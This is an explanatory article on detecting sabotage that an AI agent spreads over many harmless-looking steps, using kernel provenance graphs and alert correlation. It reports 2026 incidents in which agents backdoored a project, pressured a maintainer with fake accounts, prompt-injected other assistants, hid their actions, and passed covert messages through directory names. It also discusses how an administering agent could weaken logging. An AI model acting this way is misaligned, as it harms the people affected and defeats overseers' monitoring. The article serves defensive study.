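# Detecting sabotage that an AI agent spreads over many steps, using provenance graphs and alert correlation

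## What diffuse sabotage is and why security monitoring might catch it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model generates a request, such as to run a program, query a database or send a message. The software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to generate its next request. Each request is called a tool call. An agent trace is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and their results. Agents can work for hours or days on a company's systems, using real accounts, with a person checking only occasionally. An untrusted agent is one whose good intent its operators do not take for granted, even if they have no reason to suspect it.

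Diffuse sabotage is deliberate harm that an agent produces through many actions, none of which looks harmful alone. A reviewer who checks the actions one at a time can judge each one correctly and still miss the harm. Computer security specialists have long faced a similar problem with patient intruders and dishonest employees, and they have built tools that examine sequences of actions.

### The leak case and the backup case

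In one example, the leak case, an agent analyzes customer data for a company. On Monday it reads the customer table and writes a summary file, which is its job. On Friday, after other work, it packs the summary and some other files into an archive and sends the archive to an outside address. The agent often sends archives to contractors this way.

In the backup case, an agent that looks after servers shortens how long the company keeps its backups, which lowers storage costs. It redirects notices about failed backups away from an inbox that receives too many of them, and it deletes an old archive. Human administrators do all of these things and could defend any of them as maintenance. Together, these changes can leave the company unaware that it has nothing to restore after a failure.

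Data flow connects the steps of the leak. The contents of the table went into the summary, the summary went into the archive, and the archive went to the address, so an analyst with a good log of reads and writes can trace the data back from the address to the table. The backup case has no such path, because no step uses what an earlier step produced. The log connects the three changes only through the agent that made them, which also did everything else in its log that month. The changes are related by their combined effect on the company's ability to recover, which a log of operations doesn't record.

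### Sabotage, error and prompt injection

Either case could happen without sabotage. An agent might include the summary in the archive because it carelessly selected too many files, or shorten the retention period because it misread a policy. Such errors do the same harm as sabotage, but the agent did not act in order to cause it. Prompt injection is the use of hidden instructions, placed in material an agent reads, to redirect the agent. For example, a line in a support ticket might tell it to mail the archive to a stranger. In that case the ticket's author, rather than the agent, intends the harm.

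Whether an error, an injection or sabotage caused the leak hardly matters at first to an operator trying to stop it, since the archive is leaked in every case. The cause matters a great deal afterwards, when the operator has to decide how to respond. After an error, the operator corrects the instructions. After an injection, the operator looks for the planted text and whoever wrote it. After sabotage, the operator has reason to doubt everything else the agent has done, and every other agent that runs on the same model.

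The evidence should differ too, at least in principle. An injection's text appears in what the agent read before its behavior changed. Errors should not all favor the same outcome, and they should stop once the agent learns the fact it had wrong. Neither test is conclusive, and analysts have to infer intent because no log records it.

Direct tests for sabotage have so far found little. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a mock AI laboratory, and confirmed no attempts. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, which newer systems have since overtaken. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind the work, cautioned that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might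 not catch this. The caveat matters for diffuse sabotage because a model could reasonably be confident of success when each of its steps is defensible.

### Intruders and insiders

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled intruder who stays in a network for weeks or months and works in small steps. *Combating Advanced Persistent Threats* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical attack into four stages. The intruders first gain a foothold, for instance through a deceptive email or a software flaw. They then move from machine to machine, gaining privileges. Next, they install a way to return if defenders remove them. Finally, they find valuable data and copy it out of the network over an extended period. Because much of this resembles ordinary traffic, researchers turned to the provenance graph, a directed graph of processes, files and connections whose edges show which could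 have influenced which.

An untrusted agent could work in the same small steps, but it would not have to break in because it starts with an account. If its permissions are broad, it may never need to move to other machines or accounts. It may not need to set up a way back in either, because its operators restart it every morning. Those early stages are where an intruder most often has to do something that no employee does, so a detector tuned to them would find little in either the leak case or the backup case.

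In this respect the agent is closer to an insider threat, someone who misuses legitimate access, such as a database administrator who sells records. Passwords and permissions do not stop such a person, so security teams compare the person's behaviour with a baseline, a description of normal behaviour. Agents are harder to compare with a baseline, because one account may run hundreds of copies at once and the model behind the agent may change overnight.

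### Events, alerts and scores

All these methods work from audit events. An audit event is a log entry for one operation, such as a process reading a file, with the time it happened. An alert is a notice that a rule or a statistical model raises about one or more events. In the leak case, one rule might fire on the bulk read of customer data and another on the outgoing archive, but in a busy company both rules fire every day on innocent work. A campaign is all the steps that serve one harmful goal. Alert correlation joins separate alerts that may belong to one campaign, so that two weak alerts can together justify an investigation.

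Researchers score detectors with a few ratios, which are easiest to understand through a made-up example. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 sessions in a month, 10 of which contain sabotage. A detector flags 40 sessions, and 8 of those contain sabotage.

- Precision is the share of alerts that are right: 8 of 40, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of attacks found: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged: 32 of 990, or about 3.2%.
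- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). Here it is 0.32.

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99% of these sessions correctly. Even with a false-positive rate of only 3.2%, four out of five alerts in the example are false alarms that waste an investigator's time.

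### Two incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. They then found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, dates the activity from 25 July and counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action across two challenges, not all of them aimed at real people. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

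Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went furthest. In its October post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model also tried to prompt-inject other AI coding assistants. The Hacker News reported in *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) that the model kept going for 34 hours and, when challenged, tried to hide what it was doing by using a false persona and rewriting the project's Git history, the record of who changed what in the code.

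The model's own account, however, suggested that the incident was an error. It repeatedly described the maintainer as a simulated character, placed there as part of the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in replays with simulated tools. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the agent uses to resume a long task, ended the summary just before the malicious submission, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked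 in 3 of 25 samples.

That counts heavily against the honest-mistake reading, though it does not show a wish to do harm. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion let the task continue. Replays also have a weakness, since a model may correctly suspect that the replay is a simulation. A narrower but firmer lesson is that detection should use records that a model's explanations cannot influence. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of its own incident with Mythos 5, which found that the company's offline monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because similar invalid reasoning would have justified it. In AISI's test, network traffic records exposed the agents regardless of how they explained their actions.

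The other incident began inside OpenAI and was discovered at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intruders entered through Hugging Face's data-processing systems, collected credentials and moved between clusters of machines over a weekend. The company's monitoring software uses a language model to sort security signals from daily noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits "the correlation of those signals" with flagging the intrusion, so this is an example of alert correlation working on a live AI agent. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays 17,613 logged actions from 9 to 13 July. The company used AI analysts to go through the log, rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had to run them on an open-weight model because the commercial services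 it tried first refused to handle material that looked like an attack.

Hugging Face did not know that the agents were OpenAI's. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI calls their actions an unintended byproduct of attempts to solve the test. The agents had found that they could leave files in an internal software store, which they used as a message board. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and that its response cleared the board, although the responders did not know the board existed. By 8 July the agents had built another board out of directory names. The research nonprofit METR counted 1,206 agents and more than 70,000 messages on the boards, with over 700 agents taking part in the attack.

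Judging by the decoys, some concealment took place here as well. It is less clear whether the message boards were also meant to conceal. They went unnoticed, but the agents may simply have wanted to communicate despite their isolation, and boards built for that purpose would look much the same as ones built to escape notice.

Hugging Face, where these agents were outside intruders, caught them through its monitoring within days. OpenAI, where they were insiders, was slower to understand what had happened, even though it had legitimate control over the agents and the fullest records of what they did. Its staff had already seen an outage and patched a flaw, but according to the dates in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they connected their findings with the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. They learned of the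 link when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that it had already done so. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards for the test, and it maintains that its production safeguards would have detected the activity.

Neither incident is a pure example of diffuse sabotage, because submitting malicious code is clearly hostile on its own, as is taking credentials from another company's servers. An agent that took only steps like those in the backup case would leave much less for monitoring to detect.

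The security tools also rely on three assumptions that can go unstated when the suspect is an outsider. They assume that the suspect cannot alter the records, that hostile work differs at some point from the account's normal work, and that the steps of a campaign are linked through a file, a process or a connection, so an analyst can follow them. These assumptions may not all hold when the suspect is the agent itself.

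## How system logs become a graph of causes

An analyst needs a record of the reads and writes in between to trace the archive in the leak case back to the customer table. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is a good place to record these because a program must make a request to it, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use the network. A log of system calls covers every program on the machine, including any that an agent writes, and stays readable even when programs encrypt their network traffic.

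### From events to edges

On Linux, the usual logging tool is auditd. It adds an entry whenever a system call matches a rule the administrator has set, as Inam, Chen and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field. Event Tracing for Windows (ETW) does a similar job on Windows. The extended Berkeley Packet Filter (eBPF) gives administrators more freedom by letting them load their own small programs into the Linux kernel to run each time a chosen event occurs. The kernel first checks each program and rejects it if, for instance, it might never finish.

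*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an event by the subject that acts, the object it acts on, the time and the operation. The subject is usually a process (a running program), and the object may be a file, a network connection or another process. To turn the event into an edge of the graph, software draws an arrow in the direction information could flow. The arrow runs from the process to the file for a write, from the file to the process for a read, and from parent to child when one process starts another. Because the arrow shows only that information could have flowed, a process that opens a file and ignores the contents gets the same arrow as one that copies every line.

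The use of such graphs to investigate break-ins goes back to BackTracker, which King and Chen (2003) presented in *Backtracking Intrusions*. They built it to help an administrator who has found a suspicious file trace how it got there. BackTracker logs events at the level of the operating system, as a compromise between application logs, which are more meaningful but easy for an intruder to turn off, and records of every machine instruction, which are hard to disable but also hard to read.

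Few researchers took up the idea at first. Inam and colleagues count as many papers on system auditing at notable conferences in 2018 as in the years from 2004 to 2014 combined. In 2015, the US military's research agency, DARPA, began a four-year program called Transparent Computing, and many later studies use its staged attacks as test data.

### Tracing the leak

Here is a simplified log of the leak, with numbers in place of clock times. It treats the customer table as a file. If the table were in a database, the kernel's log would show a connection to the database server but not which table the agent queried.

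| Time | Logged event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | Agent reads customer table | table → agent |
| 2 (Monday) | Agent writes summary | agent → summary |
| 3 (Wednesday) | Agent reads price list | price list → agent |
| 4 (Friday) | Agent starts packing program | agent → packing program |
| 5 (Friday) | Packing program reads summary | summary → packing program |
| 6 (Friday) | Packing program writes archive | packing program → archive |
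| 7 (Friday) | Agent reads archive | archive → agent |
| 8 (Friday) | Agent sends archive to outside address | agent → address |
| 9 (Friday) | Agent reads support ticket | ticket → agent |

Suppose an alert points to the outside address. Backward tracing starts there and reads the log from the end, keeping only events that could have affected something already in the graph. Event 9 affects the agent, which is not in the graph yet, so the software skips it. Event 8 adds the agent, but only as it was up to time 8. Event 7 adds the archive, event 6 the packing program and event 5 the summary. Event 4 adds an edge between two nodes already in the graph. Event 3 adds the price list, event 2 connects the agent to the summary, and event 1 adds the customer table.

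Forward tracing shows how far something may have spread. Tracing from the table reaches the agent, the summary, the packing program, the archive and the address. Tracing from the price list reaches all of these except the summary, which the agent had finished writing before it opened the list. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule for tracing in both directions: a path counts as causal only if information that arrives by one edge could still leave by the next.

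In *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection*, Han, Pasquier and Seltzer (2018) use a very similar example, in which an insider collects documents from a server and sends them out. They caution that a graph built afterwards from ordinary audit logs is hard to prove complete.

Checking times at every step slows the search and leaves loops in the graph. On Friday, for example, the agent started the packing program, which wrote the archive, which the agent then read, so the arrows lead from the agent back to itself. Versioning removes such loops. *ORCHID* (Goyal, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the software freezes a node and creates a new version of it whenever the node receives information after it has passed some on.

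Version 1 of the agent reads the table and writes the summary. Version 2 reads the price list and starts the packing program. Version 3 reads the archive and sends it out. Version 4 reads the ticket. An arrow joins each version to the next. The loop is now a line from version 2 through the packing program and the archive to version 3. No path leads from the ticket to the address, so an ordinary graph search gives the right answer without checking timestamps.

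### Dependency explosion

The backward trace also picked up the price list, which is unrelated to the leak. The log records a process's inputs and outputs but not what happens inside, so the trace has to treat everything the agent had read by Friday as a possible cause of what it sent. A process with m inputs and n outputs can have up to m × n possible flows, as Li and colleagues point out, although an exact record might need only about m + n. The false links multiply as the trace passes through other long-running processes. According to *HADES* (2024), they can also spread between machines if the software draws an edge for every network connection.

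*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who spent 29 minutes reading email and browsing the web, during which a link in one email led to a malicious download. Tracing backward from the malicious program led to the browser, and from there to 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source. Timing did not identify the right one because the browser saved files with a delay, and the connection closest in time to the download was to Google.

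BEEP, the tool built by Lee and colleagues, splits a process into units of work. Many long-running programs, including all 94 that they examined, spend most of their time in a loop that takes one request, deals with it and waits for the next. BEEP finds this loop in the compiled program and adds instructions that log the start of each round. It also logs when one round leaves work for another. An output then depends only on the inputs of its own unit and of any units linked to it. In the download case, the graph shrank from 354 edges to 23 and still led to the right email. The added instructions slowed the programs by less than 1.4%.

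Other methods identify units differently. With *MPI* (2017), programmers mark the high-level tasks in an application's source code. *ProPatrol* (2018) defines units by what the user is doing, such as reading one email, and infers them from system calls. The method in *Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* (2015) recovers units from Windows ETW logs without changing the applications.

### Pruning and storage

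Another remedy is to leave things out. In the longer 2005 version of their paper, King and Chen describe a machine that logged 1,204,166 events in one day. Tracing backward from a file that an intruder had modified cut these to 9,825, and filters cut them to 28. People can work with a graph of that size; *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey of technical managers that suggests a limit of about 10 to 100 edges. However, King and Chen's machine was a honeypot, set up to attract intruders, and it had much less ordinary activity to complicate the trace than a company server would.

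A filter designed for one question can also hide evidence needed for another. One of BackTracker's filters hides files that programs read but did not change during the period, because the intruder cannot have tampered with them. In the leak case, it would hide the customer table. LogGC, a later pruning tool, originally discarded network activity on closed connections, which Inam and colleagues warn could destroy key evidence of data theft. An analyst who used both rules could lose the evidence of where the leaked data came from and where it went.

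Hossain and colleagues more cautiously drop a read or write only if tracing would still reach the same objects without it, which cut the number of events by a factor of 7 on average. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the usual investigation back to the entry point and forward again, raised the factor to 9.2. Their graphs needed only about 1.3 versions per node.

Inam and colleagues independently tested eight reduction methods on the DARPA data. Together, the methods shrank the logs by a factor of up to 10.8, or 185.4 with ordinary compression added. But anomaly detectors tended to perform worse on logs that had been reduced more. One likely reason is that reduction discards information about how often events repeat, which a baseline of normal behavior may depend on.

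People accept such losses because the volume of data is so large. A single host can generate tens of millions of events a day, according to *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018). Li and colleagues cite an estimate of 70 petabytes of logs a year for a bank with 20,000 hosts, or nearly 10 gigabytes per host per day. Goyal and colleagues cite 130 gigabytes a day for one machine.

A compact graph takes far less space than the raw log. HOLMES, which joins suspicious steps into campaigns, uses under 5 bytes of memory per event on average, so 50 million events would fit in 250 megabytes. Detectors based on neural networks can need much more memory. Goyal and colleagues give a figure of 143.7 gigabytes for analyzing one fully versioned graph.

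Inam and colleagues report that some companies delete their logs within days because they cannot afford to keep them. With a three-day limit, the record of Monday's read would be gone before the archive left on Friday.

### An agent as one long process

An agent's runtime, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, is a single long-running process. Suppose it reads 200 items and writes 100, with two reads before each write. Each write may depend on anything read before it, so the first may depend on 2 items, the second on 4 and the last on all 200. The graph therefore has to include 2 + 4 + … + 200 = 10,100 possible links.

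The runtime also works in a loop. It calls the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and starts again. Splitting this loop into rounds, as BEEP does, would gain little, because the model receives its whole context again in every round. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) defines that context as all prior inputs, outputs and reasoning, so every round would depend on all the rounds before it.

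Splitting by task works better if each task starts with an empty context. Ten tasks with 20 reads and 10 writes each would leave 1,100 possible links instead of 10,100. In the leak case, splitting would remove the price list, because the agent read it on Wednesday for another job, but keep the path from the customer table, because it runs through the summary file. Much of this gain disappears if the agent keeps a notes file and reads it at the start of every task, because the file connects the tasks again.

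When logs include the arguments and results of each tool call, software can compare the calls more closely. For example, it can match a customer's phone number in Monday's query result to the same number in Friday's message. Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, also matches reworded text by its meaning and follows material that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in another. When no content matches, it checks whether the agent would have made the call without the suspect input. On 400 scenarios that the researchers designed themselves, NeuroTaint linked sources to actions with an F1 of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system, FIDES.

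*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which attaches labels to data and gives each model reply the labels of everything in its context. This is safe but may be too cautious, for the same reason that the graph above needs 10,100 links. The paper mentions that the labels can be narrowed by working out which messages influenced a reply and then regenerating the reply from those messages alone. The narrower label is justified because the model had no other messages in its context.

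Neither kind of record directly shows when an input changes a decision but none of its content appears in the result. For example, an agent might read on Wednesday that the auditors leave on Thursday, and so wait until Friday to send the archive. Cai and colleagues' test, which removes an input, can reveal such an influence, but they designed it for attacks by outsiders who plant text in what an agent reads. NeuroTaint also uses the agent's written reasoning, which an untrusted agent could make misleading. If the agent itself is the saboteur, the main cause may be a disposition the model acquired in training. Backward tracing would then stop at the agent and find only what the agent had read.

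These reconstructions are also hard to evaluate. *AgentTrails* (2026), which presents a system for rebuilding dependency graphs from agents' logs, notes that the field has no benchmark of correct graphs for comparison.

Kernel records remain useful because they cover activity that an agent's own trace omits. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent run a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate program then read the file, and the application's trace lost the link. Their eBPF tool, which marks the processes and files that an agent influences, kept the link in all 120 runs and slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. The researchers had scripted the whole chain, so the test shows that the marking works but does not show whether an analyst would spot a real leak among the marks. The tool does not yet cover network connections, so it could follow the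 customer data into the archive but not out of the company.

A kernel log does not identify the agent responsible for an event. Wong and Chen (2026) note in *ExecWeave* that several sub-agents may share one process. Telling them apart therefore also requires records of prompts and tool calls.

### Who can change the record

Tracing can be no more reliable than the log it uses. Milajerdi and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel, the audit system and the logs from HOLMES's threat model. Goyal and colleagues exclude the same attacks, and Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained kernel privileges. These assumptions are reasonable for an agent with an ordinary account on a well-maintained machine, because the kernel denies such accounts access to the audit system. Milajerdi and colleagues also assume that the system starts clean and that the attack comes from outside, which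 is wrong if the agent is a saboteur.

An agent that maintains servers, like the one in the backup case, may have administrator rights. Inam and colleagues note that these rights are usually enough to control system-call auditing, so neither the kernel nor the log can be assumed intact on a machine that the agent administers. The agent might reduce logging for a plausible reason, such as a full disk, and an operator could defend that as maintenance too.

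Putting the logger out of the agent's reach helps. BackTracker ran the monitored machine as a virtual machine and kept the logger outside it, where an intruder could not interfere with the log. But King and Chen concede that BackTracker cannot track an intruder who takes control of the kernel inside the virtual machine. Sending each entry to another computer at once also protects what the logger recorded before such a takeover, but it does not ensure that later entries are accurate. Most companies send their logs to one central server, which Inam and colleagues call a single point of failure. The protection is lost if the agent also administers that server.

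The assumption that all influence passes through logged channels is doubtful whatever permissions the agent has. King and Chen left some channels out of BackTracker because they produced too much noise. If BackTracker counted file names as a channel, a program that listed a shared directory would depend on every program that had ever created a file there. They argued that the omission was safe because existing programs do not generally carry out tasks when a new file name appears, and an intruder who wrote a program to do so would leave traces by writing and running it. A language model, however, can act on a name it reads without a special program, and OpenAI's agents used directory names as a message board in July. Tracking these names could expose such exchanges but would also bring back much of the dependency explosion that King and Chen were trying to avoid.

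## Joining suspicious steps into one campaign

Analysts need a starting point for tracing, such as the outside address in the leak case, but monitoring rules produce far more starting points than analysts can follow. Hassan, Bates and Marino, in *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (2020), collected a week of alerts from 34 computers in everyday use at the security company Symantec, where experts staged attacks on three of the machines. Of the 58,096 alerts, only 1,104 (1.9%) came from the attacks. Stricter rules would miss attacks, because much of what intruders do is also ordinary work. Hassan and colleagues judged that 6 of the 10 techniques most common among known intruder groups could be harmless in isolation.

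Alert correlation reduces an analyst's work by grouping related alerts so that they can be judged together. Methods differ in how they link alerts. They may link two alerts because they are similar, because one step makes the other possible, or because information flowed from one step to the next.

### Alerts that resemble each other

Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (2001), compare each new alert with existing groups of alerts on features such as source, target, type of attack and time. Each feature j has a similarity SIM_j between 0 and 1. It also has an expectation E_j, again between 0 and 1, which states how closely the feature should match if the alerts really belong together. The overall similarity is a weighted average:

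similarity = Σ (E_j × SIM_j) / Σ E_j

The new alert joins the most similar group if their similarity passes a threshold. Otherwise, it starts a new group. An analyst can also set a minimum similarity for a single feature, and the alert cannot join a group that falls below that minimum, however well the other features match.

On a live network, the software joined ten alerts spread over six days. The alerts came from someone trying the same three ports on 11 machines, a few connections at a time, from two similar addresses. Over the three weeks that included this sweep, the software condensed 4,439 alerts into 604 groups.

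Resemblance works well for an attack that repeats one action, but the steps of the leak have little in common except the agent's account. Suppose one alert is for Monday's bulk read and another is for Friday's archive. The accounts have a similarity of 1 and an expectation of 1. The alert types have a similarity of 0.3 and the times 0.5, the value Valdes and Skinner give to alerts more than an hour apart, and both features have an expectation of 0.5. The overall similarity is (1 + 0.15 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.7. Any other bulk read and outgoing archive by this agent, more than an hour apart, would also score 0.7, even if the archive contained nothing from the read.

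### Steps that make other steps possible

In *Alert Correlation in a Cooperative Intrusion Detection Framework* (2002), Cuppens and Miège describe each type of attack by a precondition, which must hold for the attack to succeed, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. They connect two attacks if part of the first attack's postcondition matches part of the second's precondition. For example, one command shows an intruder which folders a server shares, and the intruder needs that knowledge to connect to one of them. Software finds all such pairs in advance and writes a correlation rule for each. The rule includes conditions, such as a requirement that both alerts concern the same machine.

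Ning and colleagues developed a similar approach at about the same time. A thesis from that work, *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation based on Prerequisites and Consequences* (2002), conjectures that alerts that fit together this way are more likely to be true than alerts that fit with no others.

Knowing what each step requires also helps software infer a step that detectors missed. Cuppens and Miège describe a six-step attack in which two detectors missed the fifth step, a change to a file that controls who can log in without a password. Their rules connect the fourth step to the fifth and the fifth to the sixth, so when alerts arrive for only the fourth and sixth, the software can add a hypothetical alert for the fifth.

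An intruder has to take steps in a certain order because each step provides access that the next one needs. An agent has most of its access from the start. It could read the customer table and send files out before it did anything suspicious, so a satisfied precondition is no evidence of an earlier hostile step. In the leak case, the match between steps would be the data itself, which the agent must have before sending it. In the backup case, none of the three changes makes another possible, so the agent could make them in any order.

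### Causal flow and attack stages

Milajerdi and colleagues' HOLMES system connects suspicious steps when the provenance graph shows that information could have flowed between them. It identifies suspicious steps using rules derived from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of what intruders have done in real attacks. ATT&CK separates tactics, which are an intruder's aims, from techniques, which are ways to achieve them. For example, copying data out of a network is a tactic, and intruders can use many techniques to do it.

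Milajerdi and colleagues give 16 rules that each assign a type of event to one of seven attack stages and give it a severity. Most rules also have prerequisites. For example, the rule for leaking sensitive data matches when a process sends data to an address outside a trusted list, but only if earlier events that led to this process matched a rule for initial compromise and a rule for internal reconnaissance.

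Each match becomes a node in a scenario graph, and edges connect it to the earlier matches it depends on. This graph is much smaller than the provenance graph it is built from. In one case, five days of logs with about 3 million events produced 86 suspicious steps. When a rule matches an event, HOLMES passes a pointer to that match to everything that later depends on the event, so it can find even a very old prerequisite immediately, without searching back through the whole history.

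A path in the provenance graph can be too weak to count as a prerequisite. Suppose an intruder controls a web server, which writes a line to its error log. An administrator later opens the log with the program cat. The graph now contains a path from the web server to cat, although cat has nothing to do with the attack. The intruder would have to exploit a separate flaw in cat to control it.

The path factor measures this difference. It is the smallest number of processes needed so that every process on the path is one of them or descends from one. If several paths join two points, HOLMES uses the lowest value. A program that the web server starts has a path factor of 1, because control of the server is enough, and cat has a path factor of 2. In the tests, prerequisites allowed a path factor of up to 3. The definition has to ignore the first process on a machine, since every other process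 descends from it and all path factors would otherwise be 1.

HOLMES also filters out matches of a kind seen during a period of harmless activity. An intruder could hide by producing the same matches, so the filter compares the amount of data too. If a web server normally reads the password file once, when it starts, HOLMES would flag it for reading much more than one file's worth of data.

The score for a scenario graph is a product over the seven stages:

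score = S_1^w_1 × S_2^w_2 × … × S_7^w_7

S_i is the highest severity among the matches in stage i, with 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage without a match gets 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The weights w_i rise from 1.1 to 1.7, so that later stages count for more. Here are the values for one of the test attacks, an intrusion through a web server:

| Stage | Step in the attack | Severity | S_i | w_i |
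|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise | Server makes part of its memory executable | Medium | 6 | 1.1 |
| Foothold | Server connects to the attacker's machine | Low | 2 | 1.2 |
| Privilege escalation | Server process gains administrator rights | High | 8 | 1.3 |
| Internal reconnaissance | Commands identify the user and the machine | High | 8 | 1.4 |
| Lateral movement | None | None | 1 | 1.5 |
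| Completing the mission | Server process sends out collected data | High | 8 | 1.6 |
| Cleaning up | Server process deletes a temporary file | Medium | 6 | 1.7 |

If every weight were 1, the score would be 6 × 2 × 8 × 8 × 1 × 8 × 6 = 36,864. With the actual weights it is 2,650,614. Multiplication makes the score rise steeply as an attack reaches new stages. Milajerdi and colleagues also tried sums, but the weighted product best separated attacks from harmless activity on their training data.

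The first test of HOLMES used nine attacks staged for DARPA's Transparent Computing program, in 20 days of logs from seven computers. The attacks scored between 608 and 4,649,220, and the highest score for harmless activity was 338. The lowest attack score came from an incomplete attack that did no damage. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the detection threshold using the same data.

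In a better test, HOLMES monitored a simulated company live for two weeks while a team attacked it. The researchers fixed all the settings beforehand without knowing the team's plans. They set the threshold at 1,378 to allow for attacks that moved between machines. They observed no missed attacks, but administrators set off some false alarms by logging in remotely from addresses outside the trusted list. HOLMES raised no alarms in another two weeks of purely harmless activity, including software updates.

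### RapSheet and the order of tactics

Hassan and colleagues doubt that HOLMES would transfer easily to a commercial product. It needs logs that go back indefinitely, which companies don't keep, and a record of normal behavior, which an intruder might influence. They also point out that it has only 16 rules, too few to cover ATT&CK, and that a fuller set would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Their own system, RapSheet, runs on a commercial monitoring tool with 67 rules and needs no record of normal behavior.

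RapSheet finds alerts that have no other alert in their causal history. It traces forward from each one and groups all the alerts it reaches. It then sorts each group by time and finds the longest sequence that follows ATT&CK's order of tactics, skipping any alerts that don't fit. In one staged attack, the sequence was execution, defense evasion, discovery and lateral movement. The group's score is the product of the scores of the alerts in the sequence. An alert's score is twice its severity plus its likelihood, each on a scale of 1 to 5, so the maximum is 15.

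RapSheet formed 681 groups from the 58,096 alerts, and 5 of the groups were attacks. A threshold low enough to catch all 5 also flagged 2.2% of the 676 harmless groups, or about 15. About one in four flagged groups was therefore an attack, compared with one true alert in 53 before grouping. Taking the order of tactics into account contributed a good deal to this improvement. When Hassan and colleagues removed duplicates and multiplied the scores of all the remaining alerts in a group regardless of order, the chance that a random attack group outranked a random harmless one fell from 99% to 79%.

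However, the sample was small. Three of the five attack groups came from repetitions of one exercise, so the test covered three distinct campaigns. The researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the results. They analyzed each computer separately, so the test does not show how well RapSheet can follow an attack from one machine to another.

### How far back the software looks

Many correlation systems compare only alerts that fall within a set period, called a correlation window. According to *Big knowledge-based semantic correlation for detecting slow and low-level advanced persistent threats*, typical windows last a few minutes, while some attacks last months. In the leak case, a ten-minute window could connect packing the archive with sending it out on Friday, but Monday's read would fall outside the window.

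A longer window requires many more comparisons. The computers at Symantec produced about 8,300 alerts a day. At that rate, the software would compare each new alert with about 58 others in a ten-minute window, or about 33,000 in a four-day window. Many of the 33,000 would match by coincidence, particularly if the software compared only accounts and times.

The same paper proposes a long, flexible window in which software replaces old events with more abstract summaries. In tests it found 84.21% of attacks and correctly passed 82.16% of harmless cases. With the same accuracy on the earlier example of 1,000 agent sessions, it would find about 8 of the 10 with sabotage and raise about 177 false alarms.

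Causal methods such as HOLMES need no window, because a path in the graph connects two events however far apart they are, but they do need the records that make up the path. RapSheet saves space by discarding parts of the graph that cannot connect any alerts. It drops a file if no alert is attached to it or appears in its causal history, and applies the same rule to a process once the process has ended. On average this removed 63% of the edges, which lets the same storage hold about 2.7 times as much history. If Monday's read raised an alert, the read and the summary file would survive until Friday. If it raised none, RapSheet might discard the link before anyone knew it was important.

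RapSheet would probably discard less data for an agent. Once the agent's runtime has triggered an alert, that alert is in the causal history of everything the runtime writes afterwards, so RapSheet has to keep the records of all those writes.

### Trying the rules on an untrusted agent

These methods should suit the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because their steps match recognizable attack stages. An agent that misuses its own account is a harder case, because Hassan and colleagues, like Milajerdi and colleagues, have an outside attacker in mind. HOLMES depends on this, since nearly all its rules for later stages require an earlier match for initial compromise.

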